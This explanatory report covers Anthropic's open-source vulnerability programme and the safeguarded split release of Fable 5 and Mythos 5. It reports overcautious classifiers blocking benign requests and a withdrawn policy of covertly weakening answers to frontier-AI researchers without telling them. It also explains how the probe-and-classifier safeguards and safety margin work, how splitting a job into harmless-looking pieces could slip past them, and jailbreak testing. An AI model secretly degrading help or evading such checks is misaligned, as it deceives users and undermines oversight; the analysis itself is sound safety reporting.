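A company that finds a flaw in its own product can assign a programmer to fix it. Anthropic reported in May that customers of its Claude Security tool had used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in their own code. Open-source software often depends on volunteers, who have to check each report, then write and release a fix.

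Many maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports from others. Several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. On average, a high- or critical-severity flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch.

Anthropic had a similar shortage of reviewers. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by 8 October. Anthropic said it had set up a $35 million fund for open-source security in August, and it now offered maintainers a way to get reports without waiting for review. Projects that join its free OSS Scanner service receive reports as soon as the models produce them, with no human check. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends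 the service only to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and accepts that many cannot.

Before then, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed findings to projects that asked for everything, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). In November, Anthropic's dashboard showed only 3,225 reports sent directly. Anthropic said the total had fallen because many reported findings duplicated its other findings, and because it had withdrawn some. Maintainers had evidently been sorting through multiple reports of the same bug.

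The best account of what such reports are like to receive comes from curl, the data-transfer tool in which Mythos Preview had found one minor vulnerability in the spring. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what happened after the project joined the service. On 5 November, curl's maintainers got a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium and the rest low, along with 23 ordinary bugs. They spent the following days on the 45 claims and reached these verdicts:

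| Verdict of curl's maintainers | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no security impact | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards. If the maintainers had followed its advice, they would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Stenberg still considered the reports high quality because 41 of them identified real problems, but he complained that they far too often classified bugs as vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year. He added that curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the number it confirmed.

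The reports were also very long. Some came with a patch that was almost right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the text and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open on 18 November. Stenberg noted that users had never run into most problems of this kind, and wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

Earlier scanners may again have left little to find in curl, and Anthropic has not named the model behind the service. But the case shows that reviewers and maintainers can judge the same report very differently. A reviewer may count a bug as valid after reproducing it, while a maintainer who knows how people use the program sees no danger. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) mentions a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Anthropic says maintainers often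 apply project-specific rules that Claude doesn't have when it assigns a rating.

### Has patching caught up?

Patching still lags behind discovery, although maintainers have fixed a larger share of the reported flaws than they had in May. The May figures below come from Anthropic's dashboard, as quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026).

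| Open-source findings of all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Reviewers have confirmed thousands of real flaws in open-source software. There is less public evidence for the thousands of *serious* flaws that Anthropic announced in April. By November, security firms had rated 1,411 of the findings in the ledger as high or critical. The confirmed flaws that Anthropic has not yet reported probably include other serious ones, and the April claim also covered commercial software, which the ledger leaves out.

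Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November, while the number without a known patch tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers were fixing roughly 100 flaws a month, and Anthropic was reporting about 650 more. At 100 fixes a month, the backlog would take almost four years to clear even if Anthropic sent no more reports. This estimate is too pessimistic in some respects, because some reports are wrong, maintainers will choose not to fix some flaws, and Anthropic misses some patches.

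In May, Anthropic expected many patches to arrive soon because the 90-day periods had just begun. For everything it had reported by 22 May, those periods ended on or before 20 August. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those first 1,596 reports, they would have covered only 39% of them. The shortage of people to write fixes explains more of the gap between reports and patches than the early date of the May count does. Anthropic's count also doesn't show how many users have installed the patches.

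In VulnCheck's much harsher assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 217 fixes, up from the 202 he had counted on 8 September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Both counts use the ledger's "fixed" label. Cornelißen compared that label with the dashboard and pointed out that maintainers had released fixes for 629 findings, so VulnCheck's figure makes the repair rate look about three times worse than it is.

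Anthropic marks a finding as a duplicate in its ledger when it is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the roughly 1,650 duplicates show that it had counted many flaws more than once. It counts a finding that repeats an issue already known elsewhere as withdrawn. VulnCheck also saw the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, but Anthropic's definition doesn't support this.

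Garrity was right, however, to question how much the advertised accuracy rate means. Anthropic says 94.2% of findings proved real, but this covers only the 6,376 that security firms reviewed, about 17% of all candidates. The rate also includes known bugs and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic describes the number of patches as a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

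For its own count, VulnCheck uses more than the ledger. It also searches public security records, including Linux kernel changes, for flaws credited to Anthropic. By 9 November it had found 442 with a CVE, an entry in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. That is about 0.5% of all CVEs published in 2026, but nearly twice the 230 shown on Anthropic's dashboard a week earlier.

Attackers are known to have used two of the 442 flaws, one in the publishing system Ghost and the other in the file-sharing program Rejetto HTTP File Server. VulnCheck took this as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. The evidence is weak, because Glasswing was meant to get flaws repaired before attackers learned of them, and flaws repaired that early would also go unused. The count also can't include the thousands of flaws that Anthropic has reported privately and that still have no public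 record.

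## Why did Anthropic split the release?

Anthropic wanted to sell its most capable model to the public without also selling the model's hacking ability. It set out most of its reasoning in April, when it withheld Mythos Preview, and completed it when it launched Fable 5 in June. The argument has five steps:

1. The skill that lets a model repair software also lets it attack software.
2. Mythos-class models find flaws faster than people can fix them, so many known flaws stay open to attack for a time.
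3. Other companies will soon have similar models and may release them without safeguards.
4. Defenders should therefore get the ability first.
5. The model is also valuable for work unrelated to hacking, so the public should have the rest of it once Anthropic can block misuse.

None of Anthropic's own rules forced it to act on this argument. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the system card for Mythos Preview states that the decision to withhold that model did not stem from the policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 places the newer model in the lower of two tiers of hacking risk, where a model gives useful help with known attack methods but still needs people to carry out a large operation. Anthropic added the extra blocks anyway because the model scored so highly on hacking tests.

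### Testing the argument

Hardly anyone disputes that the skill is dual use. Carlini and colleagues expect it to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare Mythos Preview to fuzzers, programs that find bugs by feeding software random input. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now depend on them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a person has to work out how to exploit a crash found by a fuzzer, while Mythos Preview can often write the exploit too. Cheng and colleagues called this ability one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

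Repair is also slow, and maintainers had fixed only 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by November. Even a finished patch doesn't end the danger, because it can show attackers where the flaw was. Axios reported that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public flaw in the Windows kernel. Most users take far longer than that to install an update. But if repair is the bottleneck, giving defenders a better tool for finding flaws solves only part of the problem. Anthropic accepted this on 2 June, when it said it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

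In the same post, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, which suggests a similar date. At the trend rate, the leading models would have reached the same level around November 2026, though the margin of error was wide.

Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of security tests, and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. Some of those comparisons used the weaker early version of Mythos Preview, and in others, according to Epoch AI, both models scored close to the maximum. Even so, the sceptics' point matters, because the closer rivals are, the shorter the head start Anthropic can create by withholding its own model.

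There is some evidence that defenders used the time. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Some of the increase probably came from higher spending and other companies' models. The head start was also short. Fable 5 came out 63 days after Mythos Preview, less than the usual 90-day disclosure period for a single flaw.

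The programme also had few defenders, only about 200 organisations. Anthropic chose those whose failure would do the most damage, and estimated that for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But it also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. These limits make a strong case against giving everyone the full model in June. They are a weaker argument against the split, because the defenders keep their head start for as long as Fable 5's filters work.

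The argument for giving the public everything else is that the model is useful. In its launch announcement, Anthropic cited the payments company Stripe, which reported that Fable 5 had made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, a job Stripe estimated would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Some of the other benefits in the announcement were not available to the public. The examples from drug design and genetics came from Mythos 5, and Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8.

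### What else could Anthropic have done?

Anthropic could have kept the whole model restricted, as it had since April. This would have carried the least risk of misuse, because people without access couldn't have jailbroken it. But programmers and office workers with no interest in hacking would have gone without it, and Anthropic would have lost the sales. Anthropic also forecast that rivals would make the restriction pointless within about a year. That is a better argument for releasing the model eventually than for releasing it in June, since a few more months would have let maintainers fix more flaws and let Anthropic refine its filters.

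Releasing the model without blocks would have given a volunteer maintainer the same tool as Microsoft, with no filter to stop harmless requests. But attackers would have had it too. In May, Anthropic warned that such a release would soon make it much cheaper and easier for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. Epoch AI came to a similar conclusion from public evidence. It expected that if the model were widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

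A third possibility was to train the hacking skill out of the model. No jailbreak can recover an ability the model doesn't have, which is a clear advantage over filters. But Anthropic attributes the skill to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning, so a model without it would probably be worse at checking its users' own code. Anthropic would also have needed a second model for defenders.

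Anthropic did try a version of this on Opus 4.7, released about a week after it announced Mythos Preview. During training, Anthropic experimented with reducing the model's hacking skill more than its other skills. Opus 4.7 was still notably better than Opus 4.6 at difficult programming, and it was worse at hacking than Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview was also more capable in general, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the experiment achieved. Anthropic also put blocking filters on Opus 4.7, which suggests it did not want to rely on training alone. The Chinese company Moonshot later removed cyberattack material from a model's training data, and The Next Web reported in October that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%.

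Anthropic instead put classifiers in front of one model. This let it serve both groups with the same weights and correct the classifiers after launch without retraining the model. The classifiers withhold a great deal of capability. In the Firefox exploit test, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials, while Opus 4.8, which answers the blocked requests, succeeded in 8.8%.

This option has two main drawbacks, jailbreaks and false positives. Anthropic accepted more false positives to reduce jailbreaks. It set the classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

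Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when Fable 5 was asked "What is protein?" the day after the launch, the system handed the question to Opus 4.8. Anthropic corrected that case within days, but the wider problem of false positives has continued. With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic widened the safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. It also reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, although the filters were still more likely to intervene than those on Opus 5.

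The classifiers also kept some defenders from using their best tool. Security researchers outside the approved group got help with hacking questions from Opus 4.8 instead, even if their work was legitimate. Anthropic planned to approve more people over time, but Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Axios at launch that there was no clear timeline.

### How did the safeguards become ready so quickly?

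Using classifiers made sense only if they worked, and Anthropic's public assessment of safeguards changed within 18 days. On 22 May it said that no company had strong enough safeguards. On 2 June it said that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards" that it had "yet to develop". On 9 June it called its safeguards "now robust enough for a general release".

According to Anthropic, it planned in April to try new safeguards first on an Opus model, where a failure would do less harm than on Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was the first model in this trial. Opus 4.6 had no filters that blocked hacking requests, so Anthropic had about eight weeks of experience with such filters on a publicly available model before it launched Fable 5.

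On 30 June Anthropic disclosed that it had also transferred staff from several teams in the month before the launch, doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. Outside bug hunters spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and did not find one, though UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief trial.

All this makes it believable that the safeguards were much better in June than in April, but it doesn't explain the statement of 2 June. The month of extra staffing began around 9 May, so Anthropic was probably already expanding the team when it made both of its negative statements. The testing must also have needed a nearly finished system, and some of it had probably begun by 2 June. Anthropic may have been unwilling to call the safeguards developed until it had the results. The launch announcement doesn't date the tests, so outsiders can't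 tell whether a result that arrived after 2 June changed the company's mind.

Anthropic also appears to have relaxed its requirements. On 2 June it described the challenge as making safeguards that were both strong and precise. A week later it released safeguards that it considered strong but admitted were imprecise and "still stricter than would be ideal". According to the system card, Anthropic put robustness and coverage first "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and left precision for later. Blocking nearly everything that looks like hacking is easier than telling a defender from an attacker, so this decision could have saved months.

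Anthropic also set itself a more modest goal. In earlier posts it called for safeguards that prevent misuse, but in the launch announcement it aimed only to make universal jailbreaks slow and costly. That goal is more realistic for any filter, but it is also easier to meet. So the extra staff and the Opus trial explain part of the change, and the decision to accept many more false positives probably explains much of the rest. Neither fully explains why Anthropic said it lacked robust safeguards and then released them seven days later.

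### Commercial motives

Anthropic had a business reason to hurry. Nolan reported that the company had confidentially filed for a share offering just over a week before the launch, and a new flagship product on general sale would presumably appeal to investors. Penn told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident" in the safeguards. The only public evidence that the offering influenced the timing is that the two dates are close together. Even the dates fit that explanation imperfectly, because Anthropic stated publicly that the safeguards did not yet exist at about the same time as it filed. The offering was also a reason for caution, since a serious attack carried out with Fable 5 would have been disastrous for it.

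Competition also gave Anthropic a reason to release a public version. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that AI developers spend heavily on leading models, only for cheaper open models to copy their abilities. To escape this, developers have to build a direct relationship with customers, which Anthropic could hardly do with a model that only 200 organisations could use. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 to the public but, according to Axios, it also reserved unrestricted access to its hacking-capable models for vetted researchers and partners. The two companies may have adopted similar schemes because both saw the same danger, or because restricted access had become a normal way to sell such models.

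The best evidence that Anthropic's safeguards also served its competitive interests is a different restriction on Fable 5. At launch, the model was designed to give weaker help to people who seemed to be developing frontier language models, without telling them. Anthropic said the model might otherwise speed up developers who lacked its safeguards, and estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry from researchers, it announced the evening after launch that Fable 5 would openly pass such requests to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff" and argues that it should have dropped the restriction altogether.

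Stratechery concluded from this episode that Anthropic thinks nobody else should be building frontier models. Whatever the motive, a filter that withholds help from competitors is good for business, but that does not make the hacking filters a pretext. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* considered the hidden limits the damaging part of the launch, but called the company "intellectually consistent" in filtering hacking and biology, even though those filters could frustrate users.

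A shortage of computing capacity could instead explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April. If Anthropic could not have served the model to millions of people, calling it too dangerous would have looked better than admitting the shortage. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much as the June models, which may mean that it was expensive to run. In June, Anthropic said it was limiting subscribers' access to Fable 5 because of capacity. But a company short of capacity can raise prices or set usage limits, and Anthropic did both. A shortage doesn't explain why it offered Mythos Preview only for defensive work, or why it blocked hacking requests from Fable 5 customers who were paying the full rate.

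The publicity was certainly valuable, because a developer that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising the model's power to every customer. Stratechery's writer sympathized with cynics who saw the warnings as "scare-mongering for the sake of marketing". But he accepted that the model was probably better at finding and exploiting flaws, thought the cautious roll-out was justified, and believed that Anthropic was sincere. Outside evidence supports his view of the model's ability. AISI called Mythos Preview a step up over earlier models, and Epoch AI concluded that the hacking ability of the Mythos models was more than hype. The warnings also made Fable 5 harder to safeguard. According to Semafor, Anthropic expected them to draw bad actors to the model.

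Stratechery suspected that Anthropic had a further motive for its rule of keeping all traffic for 30 days. Records of real work are among the best material for improving a model, and the essay predicted that Anthropic would eventually train on them if customers tolerated the rule. Anthropic has promised not to, but the essay objected that customers have only the company's word, because Anthropic did not give the data to a third party to hold.

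Safety explains how Anthropic divided the model better than commercial pressure does. The filters cover the abilities that outside testers found most worrying, and they annoyed paying customers, which a company interested only in sales would have avoided. Commercial pressure better explains the date. The safety argument didn't require a public release on 9 June, and Anthropic's system card gives speed as the reason it accepted such broad filters. Anthropic would say that the public also benefited from getting a useful model sooner. But a faster release also brought in revenue sooner, so the timing alone can't show which mattered more.

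## How do safeguards turn one model into two products?

Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, the classifiers around the model do the work of separating them.

### What happens to a request

The system card from Anthropic (2026) describes two stages of screening for hacking. The first is a probe, a small detector that screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. If the probe flags something suspicious, it passes the conversation to the second stage, a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system then combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block.

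This arrangement saves computing power because the probe uses activations that Fable 5 produces anyway, and the slower classifier reads only what the probe flags. It also matters less if the probe flags too much, since the classifier may still clear a harmless request. But each probe is trained on one model's activations, so Anthropic has to train a new one for each model.

To train the classifier, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges about hacking and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then added attacks written by automated systems. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works autonomously with other programs, because it expected those to enable the most widespread abuse.

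The classifiers check Fable 5's answers as well as the user's requests, so a block can come in the middle of a task. In one test of exploit writing, they stepped in after 27 turns on average. What the customer sees next depends on how they are using the model:

- On the Claude website and in the apps, the request goes automatically to Opus 4.8, and a notice tells the user which model answered.
- Through the API, the default is a refusal. The customer's software receives a reason and a category, such as cybersecurity. Developers can write their own code to try another model, or they can ask Anthropic to switch models automatically.
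- In some other Claude products, the fallback is always on, and customers cannot change it.

A fallback doesn't guarantee an answer. Opus 4.8 has its own, looser filters against hacking, so it may refuse the request too. A block can also end an automated job. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, in two tests, one of operating a computer and one of business workflows, Fable 5 scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened.

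### Which subjects trigger a block

Fable 5 launched with new classifiers for four subjects. The last column of the table shows whom Anthropic planned to exempt.

| Subject | What the classifiers look for | Exemptions announced at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Exploiting flaws and other steps in an attack, as well as many searches for flaws | Project Glasswing members using Mythos 5 |
| Biology and chemistry | Most requests | A small number of life scientists, in a later programme |
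| Distillation | Attempts to copy Claude's abilities into another model | None |
| Frontier AI development | Work such as building the systems that train large language models | None |

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic said it had already found large-scale attempts to distill Claude, and it feared that somebody would release the resulting models without safeguards.

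The Mythos models had become known for hacking, but the safeguards also cover biology. Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it was blocking more because it was concerned that well-resourced groups would use its models for dangerous research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons risk. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached it. A model reaches the higher one if it can replace the few experts who could design new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach it, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could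 probably speed up an expert team working on a new weapon, so it added the broader filter as a precaution.

One of its tests used the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. Models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished examples, so the models couldn't recall the answers. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained them for the task. The skill is useful for designing treatments, but someone could also use it to design a dangerous virus.

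Medical research often looks dangerous to someone who doesn't know its purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier can't easily distinguish a drug developer from a poisoner based only on a question about those toxins. Anthropic wrote that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, so it launched the model with almost all biology blocked. That decision hurt biologists most, even though Anthropic considers biology and medicine the field where AI could do the most good.

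### How the safety margin works

Anthropic blocks not only dangerous requests but also a band of probably harmless ones, called the safety margin, to stop dangerous requests that are disguised. Suppose the classifier gave every request a danger score from 0 to 100, and only requests that deserved 70 or more were dangerous.

If the system blocked at 70, an attacker who disguised a request well enough to lower its score from 75 to 65 would get dangerous help. If it blocks at 40, the same disguise fails. An attacker who lowered a request's score from 45 to 35 would still get past the classifier, but would gain only harmless help. The drawback of the lower threshold is that the system also blocks every harmless request that scores between 40 and 70.

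The margin protects against small errors, but it is much less useful against an attacker who splits a job into harmless-looking pieces, because every piece might score 10.

After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a list of what its hacking classifiers should and should not stop, sorted into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
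| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, writing secure code, fixing known flaws | Allow, with some false positives |

Consider again the online shop that shows customers each other's invoices. Its programmer might send Fable 5 three requests.

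**Fix a bug.** She explains that customers can see other people's invoices and asks for a fix. The flaw is already known, so the request is benign and Fable 5 should answer it. But her message describes a security hole, which makes it borderline, so the classifier may send it to Opus 4.8 anyway. This became more likely in late June, when Anthropic added another classifier that flagged more routine coding and debugging.

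**Find flaws in this code.** She pastes in the shop's code and asks what else is wrong with it. Under Anthropic's rules, this request is low-risk if other public models could find the flaws, but high-risk if only a Mythos-class model could, in which case Fable 5 should not help. The request reads the same either way, and nobody knows which flaws the code contains until somebody has searched it. A classifier therefore can't apply the rule reliably at the start of a conversation, which may be one reason Anthropic blocked so many of these requests.

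**Build an attack chain.** She asks for a program that combines the invoice flaw with others to take over the shop's server. The classifier should block this even if the shop has hired her to test its defences. On 30 June Anthropic called such a request clearly dangerous. It later listed exploit writing in the high-risk category instead, and accepted that security professionals do it every day. Because a classifier can't check who is asking or with whose permission, Anthropic said it would keep blocking such work on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

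### What the safeguards cost users

Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions with a fallback is an average over all users, and technical users probably met the filters more often. Digital Applied (2026) cites the system card's results on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, where Fable 5 triggered a safeguard and Opus 4.8 took over partway through in 20.9% of trials. Mythos 5 scored only slightly higher overall, so the switch often did little harm to the score. Neither percentage shows how many of the blocked requests were harmless.

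Security researchers complained about the safeguards immediately. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM X-Force, wrote that Fable 5 "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. SC Media also cites Matt Suiche, a security veteran, who found that the words "write secure code" were enough to trigger the safeguards. Anthropic lists secure coding as benign, so that block was a false positive by its own standards. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

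Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better than a refusal, which is true for most questions. But customers who chose Fable 5 for its ability on long, difficult tasks could find a weaker model finishing the work.

The 30-day retention rule affected a different group: businesses with agreements that Anthropic would store nothing. It applied even if they bought Fable 5 through another company's cloud service. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that Anthropic already kept data from consumer subscriptions for a time, so Pro and Max users noticed no change. A law firm, however, might have promised its clients that no supplier would keep their documents. It could stay with an Opus model, which the new rule didn't cover, but it would then miss the improvement it wanted.

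Anthropic promised to delete the stored data after 30 days "in almost all cases" and to log every time an employee looked at it. The retention rule still put some customers off. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, commentator Zvi Mowshowitz listed data retention and the "sometimes comically" broad biology filter among his reservations, but called Fable 5 obviously the best model otherwise.

In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the system that will leave these records with the customer. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn. By default, the customer's own staff carry out any human review. Until the system is available, Anthropic lets eligible customers go without any retention, even though it then can't search their past traffic for attacks spread across many requests. This suggests that it considers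 the risk from these customers small.

### The limits that users could not see

Users could tell when the filters for hacking, biology and distillation had stopped Fable 5, but not when Anthropic's original limits on frontier AI development had weakened an answer. Willison (2026) preserved the passage about these limits from the first version of the system card.

According to the passage, Anthropic could change the user's prompt before the model received it, adjust the model's activations to steer its behaviour, or use a version with a small amount of extra training. The targets included systems for preparing and running large language model training, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

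Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The company argued that a technical limit would also stop the people most willing to break that rule.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers were protesting within hours of the launch. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, said this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research, so the policy would let the frontier advance while concentrating power in one company.

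Anthropic gave way the day after the launch, and by 11 June it had revised the system card to describe an ordinary, visible fallback.

One argument for hiding a safeguard is that people who see a block know they have triggered it and can reword the request until it gets through. A weakened answer gives them much less to learn from. In Anthropic's own tests, an automated attacker learns when the classifiers have blocked it and can go back to try a different approach. Human testers in a bug-hunting contest couldn't go back in this way, which Anthropic counted as a reason to be less confident in the good results.

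The same secrecy harms honest users. An engineer who gets a poor answer about training a model can't tell whether the question was hard, the model made a mistake or Anthropic had limited the model. She may waste days on bad advice. She also can't report a false positive she doesn't know about, which makes the filter harder to correct. The 0.03% estimate did little to reassure users, because nobody outside Anthropic could check whether they were in that group.

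The reversal ended the secrecy but left the restriction in place. Howard's objection still applied, because Anthropic could use the full model for work that it blocked for others. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

### How the line has moved since June

Anthropic changed the biology safeguards first, introducing a classifier on 7 August that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. It had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the written rules for which content to allow or block, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 could now explain a blood test or help a student with cell biology. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to an Opus model, by then the newer Opus 5, so it remained unsuitable for professional drug research.

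The largest change for programmers came with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's system card says that every user may now use the model to search for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which people write software. Fable 5.1 still refuses to look for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that companies ship to customers. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of their own products, while attackers often have only the binary.

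This rule is much easier to apply than the old one because the classifier can identify the type of file it receives. But it is only a rough guide to intent, because anyone can read open-source code, and thousands of reported flaws in open-source software remain unpatched.

But allowing these searches probably gave attackers little they couldn't already get. Anthropic's Opus 5, released over the summer, also lets all users search source code. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, Opus 5 caused a crash in 79.4% of trials, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 78.7%. Mythos 5.1 was better at exploitation, building working Firefox exploits in 98% of trials, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5. By September, then, the Mythos models were no longer clearly ahead at finding flaws in source code, at least on this test, but they were still ahead at building exploits. That difference may also explain why Anthropic kept sending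 blocked hacking requests to Opus 4.8, which is much weaker at exploitation, after it had moved biology requests to Opus 5.

The safeguards also allow Fable 5.1 to write an input that demonstrates a flaw, for example by crashing a program. They do not allow it to write a working exploit or carry out a penetration test.

Anthropic reported that its hacking filters intervened about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Elsewhere in the same announcement, it described this as 60% fewer *false positives*, which is a stronger claim. Some of the drop came from allowing a kind of request that Anthropic had previously meant to block. The classifier also became more accurate and blocked secure coding and repair work less often than Fable 5's had, so Anthropic could widen the safety margin and still block fewer harmless requests.

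Fable 5.1 also made distillation harder. People using new API accounts can no longer edit Claude's earlier messages while keeping the record of its reasoning, which was a known way to extract that reasoning and train another model on it.

The number of blocks fell again with Fable 5.2 in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer for hacking and 40% fewer for biology. If the 60% drop for hacking is comparable to the earlier 60% drop from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 blocks about a sixth as many hacking-related requests as Fable 5 did over the summer. This estimate is rough because the earlier figure covers only Claude Code, while the newer one also covers Anthropic's chat and office products. Anthropic says the safeguards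 are as robust as before.

The shop programmer's first request is now much less likely to trigger a block, and Fable will search her source code for other flaws. Her request for the attack chain still goes to Opus 4.8, as it did in June, unless Anthropic has approved her for Mythos.

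## How well did the safeguards hold in tests?

Fable 5's safeguards cut its hacking ability to about the level of Opus 4.8 when nobody tries to bypass them. They are also hard to bypass. Testers found no universal jailbreak before the launch or in the main tests published since, but UK AISI made progress towards one within days.

### How much ability the safeguards remove

Anthropic measured the model's hacking ability by running Mythos 5 with the safeguards off. It said it published no separate scores for Fable 5 because the classifiers triggered so consistently that Fable 5 performed nearly the same as Opus 4.8, the fallback model.

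| Test and what it counts | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average steps towards a full exploit, out of 16 | 10.75 | 9.90 | 5.56 | Close to Opus 4.8 |
| OSS-Fuzz: caused a memory crash or worse | 80.0% | 76.7% | 61.5% | Close to Opus 4.8 |
| OSS-Fuzz: could write to memory it shouldn't reach, or worse | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% | Close to Opus 4.8 |
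| CyberGym: triggered the known flaw | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% | Close to Opus 4.8 |
| Firefox 147: built a working exploit | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% | Close to Opus 4.8 |

The gap is widest on the Firefox 147 test, where Mythos 5 built a working exploit in 221 of 250 trials and Opus 4.8 did so in 22. Opus 4.8 often gained control of the processor's registers but rarely went on to run its own code.

The models are much closer on tasks that stop short of an exploit, with Opus 4.8 less than six percentage points behind on CyberGym. The fallback therefore removes most of the model's skill at building exploits but much less of its skill at finding flaws. Opus 4.8 also has its own filters, which Anthropic switched off for at least the ExploitBench runs, so a Fable 5 customer would probably get less help than the Opus 4.8 scores suggest.

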